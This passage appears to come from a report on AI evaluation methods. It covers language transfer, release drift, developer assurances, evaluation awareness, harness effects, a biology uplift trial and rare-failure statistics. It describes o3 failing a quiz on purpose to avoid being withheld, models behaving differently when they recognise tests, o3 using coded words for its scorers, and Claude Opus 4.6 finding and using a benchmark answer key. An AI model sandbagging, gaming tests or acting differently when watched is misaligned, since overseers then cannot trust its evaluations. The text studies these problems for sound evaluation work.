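Published safety tests mostly cover the strongest models and questions in English. People with poor internet access may instead use small, quantized models that run on an ordinary computer, and ask questions in a local language. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) tested five such models and one frontier model on 12 medical questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. They asked the questions in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. Two Hausa speakers independently compared the answers with Nigeria's treatment guidelines, giving 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a partial one, 0 for a wrong or unusable one and −1 for a harmful one.

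| Models | Average score in English | Average score in Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five small, quantized models | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| One frontier model | 2.00 | 1.75 |

The small models' English scores would have been a very poor guide to their answers in Hausa. One model failed to answer most of the Hausa questions in time, and another often replied in Swahili. The two medical models among them did no better in Hausa than general models of similar size.

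The study is small. Six models answering 24 questions each should have produced 144 responses, but the raters had only 128, partly because some calls to the frontier model failed. The frontier model's averages may therefore be based on as few as eight answers. The second rater scored the small models at 0.18 in Hausa, slightly above zero, but agreed that they were far behind the frontier model. The raters often disagreed about which answers were harmful, so estimates of the small models' rate of harmful answers in Hausa range from 25% to 38%.

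The results also don't show how much of the decline quantization caused. The frontier model differs from the small models in size and training as well as precision, and Gabriel and colleagues did not test any of them at full precision. To isolate the effect, they would have to give the same model the same questions before and after quantization. Whatever the cause, a clinic that plans to use a quantized model in Hausa needs test results for that model in Hausa.

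### Changes within a single release

A model's behaviour can change after its release. Williams and colleagues found that ChatGPT's rates of misbehaviour typically varied more within one release than from one model to the next. Above the 75th percentile, however, the changes between models were larger, so the largest changes came with new models.

OpenAI's updates to system prompts and other settings may have caused some or all of the variation within a release. If they did, the served system was changing while the model's name stayed the same, which is the problem Abraham and Bucknall describe. Users may also have made different requests, which could have caused variation even if the system stayed the same.

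Chance probably contributed too, because a week's sample is much smaller than a whole release's. If 200,000 conversations are spread evenly over ten weeks, a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies will turn up about twice a week. It could easily appear four times one week and once the next with no change in the underlying rate. The finding means that an average for a release may be a poor estimate of the rate in any particular week, not that updates within a release matter more than new models do.

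### Testing the served system again

The most direct check is to repeat the test on the system people are using. An evaluator can send the same prompts every week and look for changes without knowing what the company did. Detecting small changes requires many prompts, however. An evaluator needs roughly 2,300 responses each time for an 80% chance of noticing that a failure rate has risen from 1% to 2%. The result also applies only to the period of the test, since the company could update the system the next day.

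Providers' contracts can discourage outsiders from benchmarking their models. Abraham and Bucknall found that, of the nine providers, Cohere, which came second in their ranking, restricts benchmarking outright, and five others prohibit competing uses in terms that could cover it. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

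### Rules that trigger a new test

Nobody can repeat a full evaluation after every small change. The European Union's AI Act and related guidance use terms such as "substantial modification" for changes that create new duties, but Abraham and Bucknall find these terms too vague, especially for changes outside the model itself. They propose three triggers:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
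|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, tools or another part of the system | Disclose the change within a set period |

The capability trigger is partly circular, because someone must already have tested the new version to know that its abilities have shifted. A short test could show when the long one is needed, but its threshold would have to allow for chance. With only ten attempts, a rise from three successes to six could count as a large shift even though the model's abilities had not changed. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers could also tune their models to the fixed prompts, and suggest rotating the tests or keeping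 some private.

The component trigger avoids the circularity because a company knows when it edits a system prompt. But as proposed, it requires only disclosure. A new classifier that made the system much worse would therefore lead to a new evaluation only if one of the other tests revealed the damage. A stricter rule could require a short test after every such change. Reynolds's audit would help keep that test short because it re-examines only the links that an update affects.

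### Developers' written assurances

Outside tests cannot reveal some relevant facts, such as whether training encouraged a model to hide its reasoning. For its evaluation of GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. But Lucas Sato of METR explained in an online discussion that METR left the checklist's exact wording out of its public report. Sato also agreed that the report should have named the GPT-5 model METR tested, gpt-5-thinking.

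METR disclosed more in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version of GPT-5.1 for programming. According to METR, OpenAI stated, among other things, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them independently. It also used an earlier snapshot of the model when it checked failed attempts by hand for faulty tasks.

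For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received updated answers from OpenAI and tested both the final snapshot and a "railfree" version. This reduces the risk of scoring the wrong model, though readers still have to trust OpenAI that the snapshot was final. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

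A developer's assurance that it released the version tested is better than nothing, because signing a specific false statement is riskier for a company than staying silent. But METR's published summary for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max doesn't state that OpenAI released the version METR tested. A developer could easily provide this assurance, along with a hash of the tested files and a promise to tell the evaluator when it changes them.

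## Whether test settings show what happens in real use

Even if a developer proves that it released exactly the model an evaluator tested, the model may behave differently in real use. It may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Its capabilities also depend on the software around it and the skill of its users, both of which often differ between the test and real use.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

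Researchers separately measure three aspects of evaluation awareness: whether a model can tell a test from real use when asked, whether it mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test, and whether it acts differently because it thinks it is in one. A behaviour score is misleading only if the model acts differently, but the other two aspects are much easier to measure.

Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 recognises tests and how often it mentions them. They collected the model's transcripts from real ChatGPT conversations, a deployment simulation and traditional tests. The traditional tests included scenarios that tempt a model to scheme or cheat, coding tasks, competition mathematics and other questions, some public and some private. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each full transcript and judged whether it came from real use or a test. Needham and colleagues had used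 this kind of detector in their 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*.

Other copies of GPT-5.2 searched the model's chain of thought, one for statements that the model was in an alignment test and another for metagaming (reasoning about being scored or supervised).

| Share of transcripts | Real use | Traditional tests | Simulated deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
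| Detector calls it a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% | 2.1–14% |
| Model says it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.007–0.05% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% | 0.05–0.31% |

(Williams and colleagues say only that the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. The last column gives the ranges this implies.)

The detector recognised nearly all tests of every type. Its reasoning suggests it relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. GPT-5.2 itself mentioned tests much less often than the detector recognised them. Even in alignment tests, it mentioned the type of test at most about a quarter of the time.

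These figures show how misleading a test could be if a model behaved differently when it recognised one. A model might misbehave in 10% of the conversations it thinks are real and in none that it thinks are tests. If it recognised tests as well as the detector does, at most 1.1% of test conversations would seem real to it, so it would misbehave in at most 0.11% of them. In production, 94.6% of conversations would seem real to it and it would misbehave in 9.5%, about 86 times the test rate. A deployment simulation would give a rate between 8.6% and 9.8%, because the model would think few of the simulated conversations were tests.

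This is a worst case rather than a description of GPT-5.2. The detector also read the whole transcript, and the researchers had asked it to look for signs of a test, advantages that a model in real use lacks. But the comparison favored the simulation, because GPT-5.2 was answering conversations from its own deployment rather than an older model's.

### What a search of the reasoning can miss

A model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic examined its models' internal states. Anthropic found signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, in 16% of a test for destructive actions while coding, and in under 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9%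 of transcripts from one alignment test. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that models recognise tests much more often than they say so, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the 9% comes from a different test.

A model's mentions of being evaluated are hard to count when it uses unusual words for them. In OpenAI's study of metagaming, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 increasingly used words like "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be scoring it. They noticed this only after reading many transcripts by hand, and a search for "test" or "evaluation" would have missed it.

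Automated monitors can also raise false alarms. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked flagged ChatGPT replies by hand, they confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the sample, a quarter of the rate that Williams and colleagues' monitor gave for GPT-5.2. The samples differ, so false alarms may not explain the whole gap. None of the confirmed cases showed the model identifying its setting as real use.

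### Evidence that awareness changes conduct

A model that recognises a test may still do what it would have done otherwise. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, a model fills in a private survey that will determine what powers it gets. It must then give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse the powers if the answers seem too power-seeking. During the part of o3's training that rewarded solving hard problems, the model reasoned more and more about who might check its answers. Its rate of misconduct fluctuated but ended close to where it had started.

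Awareness of being tested can also coincide with worse behaviour. In OpenAI's quiz test, the model learns that a high score would stop its developer from releasing it. After that training, o3's metagaming in this test increased, and the share of runs in which it failed on purpose rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that recognising a test makes a model look safer than it is. The model may also misjudge what the test rewards, for instance by deciding that it should follow every instruction when the evaluator wants it to refuse.

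Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't gives only weak evidence that awareness of being tested changes its behavior. A blatant temptation might make the model both suspicious and well behaved, even if neither caused the other. To show that awareness has an effect, researchers have to change the awareness and keep the task the same.

OpenAI and Apollo Research varied a model's reasoning about being tested in their work on scheming, as Vishwarupe and colleagues describe. The model engaged in more covert misconduct when the researchers suppressed this reasoning and less when they inserted it, which is good evidence that awareness of being tested affected the scores. They also found that training against scheming reduced covert misconduct but made the model more aware of its situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from that awareness and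 could disappear in real use. The experiment doesn't give the rate of misconduct in real use, because the scenarios were still artificial after the researchers suppressed the reasoning about tests.

### Which claims survive a difference between test and use

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a way to decide what an evaluator can still claim. They define the evaluation differential as

ED = P_T − P_D

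where P_T is the rate of a behaviour when a task looks like a test, and P_D is the rate when the same task looks like ordinary use. The difference may have nothing to do with awareness. For example, AISI found a gap of 24 percentage points in models' sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question.

How much a differential matters depends on the claim. A single success in a test shows that a model can do something under those conditions, whatever the differential. A differential greatly weakens a claim about how often the model does it, although the test rate still gives an upper or lower bound if the evaluator knows the direction of the difference. A claim that a rate is below some threshold can be false. In Vishwarupe and colleagues' invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the threshold is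 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5 + 20 = 25%.

This claim fails if the rate in use exceeds the test rate by more than five points, so the evaluator only needs to know whether the differential could be that large. More runs of the same test can't settle this. Suppose half of an evaluator's runs look like tests and half look like ordinary use. A model that misbehaves in all the test-like runs and none of the ordinary ones averages 50%, and so does a model that misbehaves in half of each. The differential is 100 points for the first model and zero for the second, but only separate averages for the two kinds of run would reveal this.

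Vishwarupe and colleagues propose estimating the differential by running the same model version on the same task in both the test setting and a realistic one, and scoring both by the same rule. The evaluator then removes suspicious features one at a time to find out which of them matter. The researchers have so far applied this procedure only to published reports on three earlier cases, and none of the reports contained enough information to calculate a differential. Some tasks also have no realistic version because they exist only as tests. And someone must decide what ordinary use looks like, so a developer acting alone could choose a setting that makes its model look good.

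Deployment simulation avoids the comparison but covers only situations that arise in real conversations. A chance to falsify safety logs, for example, is unlikely to come up in ChatGPT. To learn what a model would do with that chance, an evaluator has to invent the situation and then find out whether the model's behavior depended on noticing that it was invented.

### One model, two harnesses

Recognising a test can also distort the measurement of a model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research, when it guessed from their unusual form that they came from a benchmark. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, it worked out which one, found the answer key and used it. Its score on those questions doesn't show how well it would research an ordinary user's question, which has no answer key.

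Harnesses can change a score much more. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple two-dimensional games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter" harness, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

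| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort levels. Changing the harness raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum effort and more than fivefold at low effort. An evaluator therefore couldn't use a fixed ratio to convert scores between the two harnesses, even for a single model.

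OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out each game afresh at every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model gradually lost access to its earlier moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

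OpenAI recommends that evaluators use these settings because ChatGPT and Codex use them. The company benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its claim that the settings matter. ARC Prize is keeping the standard harness because it lets people compare different companies' models under identical conditions, and it will report both scores from now on. Which score is more useful depends on the target condition. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to someone who uses Astra in Codex, while a customer whose own software discards the reasoning may get results closer to the standard harness score. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities should try the stronger harness, since the weaker one could hide an ability that users would have.

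Comparing scores across the two harnesses gives a wrong picture of progress. OpenAI claims in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%. Many news reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made the same mistake. That comparison suggests a gain of 92 percentage points, but the gain is 55 points when both models use the standard harness.

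ARC Prize ran the same model on the same benchmark with different harnesses, so its comparison is a good test of whether a score carries over from one harness to another. The comparison doesn't test whether skill at the benchmark's games carries over to work, and ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### From biology benchmarks to the laboratory

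Many uses of a model depend on a person asking the right questions and acting on the answers. Strong models have outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and experiment troubleshooting, raising fears that they could help beginners make viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether these scores translate into better lab work by beginners.

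The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know which participants had used a model.

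The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues would have needed at least 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% at a one-sided significance threshold of 0.05. The trial rules out very large benefits from these models but not moderate ones.

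Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat:

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell culture, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The p-value for cell culture is 0.059 for all participants and 0.025 for those who attended regularly. The second comparison is less reliable because the regular attenders are no longer a random selection, and the models may have influenced who stayed. People with language models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

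The participants' experience helps explain why high benchmark scores led to so little practical benefit. The language models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because many of the skills are easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, participants with language models came to think less of the models' help, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

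The trial tests whether models that can answer questions about biology can also help a beginner do it. It can't show how much the models would have helped trained biologists, a team, or someone with a year instead of eight weeks. The estimate for a "typical" task applies to tasks outside the trial only if they resemble the five that Hong and colleagues chose, and only to models from mid-2025.

### More code, but not much more software

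In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how much of the extra work that AI makes possible ends up in finished products. Their data covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and they used Microsoft's records to see when each one adopted an AI tool. The tools were of three kinds: autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside the developer, and agents that work on a task alone.

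Nobody assigned the tools at random. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier, and compared how the two went on. They chose the earlier year because many apparent non-adopters now use AI privately. With all three kinds of tool, the increases were much smaller for finished software than for code:

| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
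|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Their explanation is that people still have to review the code, combine it and decide when to release it. They model each stage as combining the output of the stage before with new human effort. A simplified version for one stage, with equal weights on the two, is

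Y = (½ · A^ρ + ½ · H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here Y is the stage's output, A is the input from the previous stage and H is human effort. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily A and H can replace each other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If A rises from 1 to 2.8 and H stays at 1, Y rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise Y by only 26%. As with the legal memos, the result depends heavily on the people who check the work.

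More releases don't necessarily mean more use either. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

Since developers chose when to adopt the tools, some may have adopted them just as they started a busy project. Matching developers on earlier activity reduces this problem. Demirer and colleagues also found that adopters and their matches had followed similar trends before adoption, and they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check. These precautions make a large bias less likely, but they can't rule it out the way random assignment would. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for internal use, and it measures quality only indirectly.

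The study tests whether gains in writing code lead to more finished software, not whether a benchmark score predicts either. It also shows how quickly an estimate can go out of date when the tools change. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%, and adding both kinds of agent brought the increase to 180%. Applying the autocomplete figure to the newer tools would therefore have greatly underestimated the increase in commits. The error for releases would have been much smaller, because they rose by about 10% with autocomplete and 30% once the agents were added.

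### What a randomized trial can carry over

Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from what the researchers gave to one of them. This holds only if the groups stay separate, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of control groups that secretly use AI and of models that change during a study. Four of the 76 people in Hong and colleagues' internet group admitted occasionally using AI tools, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. People in the other group could switch freely between models, so the estimate applies to a mixture of models, not to any one version.

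The guidelines recommend that a stated result name the people, the kind of AI access, the effect, the comparison and the period. For the biology trial, that would be roughly: among novices, adding mid-2025 language models to the internet multiplied the rate of completing the core tasks by an estimated 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) over eight weeks. Any broader claim needs more evidence. The guidelines also suggest a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about what AI causes, which none of the cell culture results meets. Nobody has shown that following the guidelines improves studies, as their authors acknowledge.

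Researchers can sometimes apply a trial's results to another workplace by using Pearl and Bareinboim's formula to reweight them, for instance by the new workforce's shares of beginners and experts. The trial must have included enough people from both groups. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience or reasoning ability altered the effect of language models, but they could check this only for cell culture because too few people succeeded at the other tasks. All their participants were novices, so their results could not be reweighted to represent professional virologists.

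Developers' experience could greatly affect how much AI coding tools help them. In a randomized trial that Demirer and colleagues cite, Becker and colleagues (2025) found that the tools reduced experienced developers' productivity by 19%. Demirer and colleagues found large increases in coding activity, with greater increases among less active developers. The two studies also differ in their tools, tasks and measures, so nobody can tell how much of the contrast comes from experience. Averaging their results would not give a sensible prediction for a particular company.

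Reweighting doesn't help with a later model, because the treatment itself has changed. A stronger model with working safety classifiers might help novices less with these tasks than the model Hong and colleagues tested with its classifiers turned off, so the old estimate isn't a reliable minimum. Assuming that the old upper limit of 2.62 still holds is even riskier, since later models may no longer make the mistakes with DNA sequences that held people back. The comparison group changes too, because people become better at using AI and "internet only" means something different once search results contain AI-written answers.

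Evaluators could look for a rule that predicts gains in the laboratory from gains on a biology benchmark. One trial is not enough to fit such a rule, because a line of any slope can pass through a single data point. They would need trials with several generations of models to fit it, and at least one more trial to check it.

Trials are slow compared with the pace of new models. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it 180 days later, in February 2026. If time horizons double every 130 days, they grew about 2.6-fold in that time, although they measure mostly software work and may be a poor guide to laboratory skills. Evaluators could shorten the delay by keeping the protocol, the laboratory and the assessors ready for the next major model. They could also repeat only the cell culture task, on which enough people succeed for a moderately sized trial to detect a difference.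 That result would not show whether a newer model can help novices complete the DNA assembly, where earlier models often gave wrong advice.

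## Estimating rare failures from a limited test

Hong and colleagues' biology trial had too few participants to detect a moderate benefit. Sample size is a much bigger problem for failures that appear only over millions of uses. Suppose a model gives dangerously wrong advice in one of every million replies. A test of 5,000 ordinary prompts has a 99.5% chance of missing the failure, yet it would happen about 1,000 times over a billion replies.

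### What a clean test rules out

If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Bounds of this kind go back to at least 1934, as *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes. The rule is a good approximation even for small tests. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an evaluation protocol, gives exact upper limits of 13.9% after no false positives in 20 cases and 5.4% after none in 54, while the rule gives 15% and 5.6%.

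| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,000 | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a simulation of 1 million conversations contains at least one case is

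1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

A clean result is therefore about 90% likely if the model has this fault and certain if it doesn't, so it is hardly evidence either way. Kaur proves more generally that, for any limit on the number of trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result can't be informative, however varied the prompts are. A clean simulation of a million conversations may still be enough for a mild failure, because it puts the rate below about three in a million.

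The bound also requires independent trials. Suppose an evaluator collects 50 replies to each of 20 prompts and finds no failures in the 1,000 replies. If failure depends entirely on the prompt, the test contains only 20 independent trials, and the upper bound is 14% instead of 0.3%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives examples from developers' reports. One OpenAI result comes from repeated runs of a single task, and an Anthropic result counts tasks, with 30 attempts at each. A published rate of 0% may not mean zero failures if the developer gives no denominator or rounding rule, since 400 failures in a million runs would round to 0.0%.

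### OpenAI's threshold for new kinds of failure

Williams and colleagues also had to decide how common an unknown kind of misbehaviour would have to be for their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations to find it. In their preregistration, they assumed that the audit finds every new type that occurs at least 10 times in the sample. They allowed for at most 10 new types and a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each type. The detection threshold θ is the lowest rate that satisfies

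P(Binomial(N, θ) ≤ 9) ≤ 0.05 / 10 = 0.005

For a sample N of about 700,000 conversations, θ is 0.00286%, or one in 35,000. A type this common would be expected to occur 20 times. The expected number has to be well above 10 because a type expected 10 times would, by chance, appear fewer than 10 times in 46% of samples.

The audit found no new type. If the assumptions hold, Williams and colleagues can rule out any new type at or above the threshold, with a 5% risk of error. A type slightly below the threshold could still occur about 28,000 times in a billion conversations.

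The assumption about the audit is the hardest to defend. Williams and colleagues' only evidence for it is that their audit would have caught calculator hacking, which was relatively common, and they call this evidence limited. If the audit detected only half of all occurrences, at random, and had to detect 10, the threshold would double to one in 17,500. If it couldn't detect a subtle kind of deception at all, no sample would be large enough to reveal it.

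### Forecasting from near-failures

Counting failures throws away information. A prompt that received a harmless reply may have had a one in 1,000 chance of a harmful one, or one in a trillion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to forecast failures that never occurred in the test. For each prompt they estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that a reply shows the behaviour, and convert it to a score:

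ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect that for many distributions the logarithm of this share is nearly a straight line at the upper end:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is the one at which S equals 1/n, which gives

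ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a, and p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

In an invented example, the fitted line passes through the first two rows below. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln p by two thirds:

| One prompt in | has at least this chance of a harmful reply |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

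A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would probably contain no harmful replies, but according to the forecast, some prompts in a large deployment will be much more dangerous than any in the test.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For most of these tests, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This takes little compute but misses responses that give the same information in other words.

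| Forecast of the highest probability | Extreme-value method | Log-normal curve fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, on a logarithmic scale | 50x | 250x |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. If this figure and the average error come from the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average factor of at least 3,000. The largest of these errors probably involve probabilities close to zero, because the average absolute error was below 0.02.

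Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling hundreds of replies per prompt and searching them for a keyword. The average error was about 1.5x. The results support using the method for deployments up to about a hundred times the size of the test, with wide margins of error. Their forecasts of total risk went up to 500,000 queries. They expect the method to extend to billions, but nobody has checked a forecast at that scale.

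### When the worst prompts are of another kind

The forecast fails if the highest scores in deployment have a different cause from the highest scores in the test. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 contains a corrupted file that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 conversations has a 99% chance of containing no such file. The estimate of the one-in-100,000 risk from the line in the example above would then be 1.7%, when the actual risk is about 50%.

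Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real WildChat prompts that the dataset marks as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60, although the second set was only eight times as large. They chose this example to illustrate a large error, but 8 of their 40 held-out prompt sets had larger ones.

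They trace the error to three sources. Random variation in which prompts enter the test usually raises the forecast. A tail that isn't straight can raise or lower it, and missing a rare kind of prompt in the test lowers it. Jones and colleagues' own forecasts were more often too high than too low, so the direction of the error on one set of prompts doesn't reliably predict its direction on another.

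Common prompts give no information about rare prompts that are unrelated to them, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They train the model so that the highest scores in a large set of prompts fall on an extension of the line fitted to a small set. This reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold in a game where a model must keep a password secret, but typically only about threefold on the toxic prompts.

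### Oversampling failures and reweighting them

Evaluators can also make failures common on purpose and then correct for having done so, which is called importance sampling. Let P(x) be the probability of x in the target condition and Q(x) its probability under the altered sampling. If h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the failure rate is

rate = average over samples from Q of [P(x) / Q(x)] · h(x)

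For example, a model might give a harmful reply to some question once in 10,000 times, while an altered version does so 20% of the time. An evaluator who draws 500 replies from the altered version gets about 100 harmful ones. Each harmful reply has an average weight of 1/2,000, so the estimate is (100 / 500) × (1 / 2,000), or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones.

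Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways to estimate how often small models produce a particular token (a word or part of one) in response to random prompts, when the true rate is between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did best, followed by a method that extrapolates from the model's internal activations, and both beat ordinary sampling. However, importance sampling has to find some prompts that cause the failure. If a failure depends on something like a secret code that no search can find, the estimate will probably be zero. The prompts were also strings of independently chosen tokens, which are much simpler than real conversations.

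Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, keep the prompt fixed and oversample harmful replies. They create an unsafe version of a model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sample replies from it, and reweight them to estimate how often the original model would reply harmfully. On five small open models, this method used 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling and generally produced matching estimates. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a rate near one in 10,000.

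Angell and colleagues also found that testing only one reply per request can miss many harmful answers. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely reply, it answered only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The wording of a request also greatly affected the risk. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the worst of 25 harmless-looking rewordings raised Phi-4's estimated risk of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

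Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the original requests probably had versions in both groups. That makes the task easier than predicting the risk of new requests. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering.

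### Failures that take several forms

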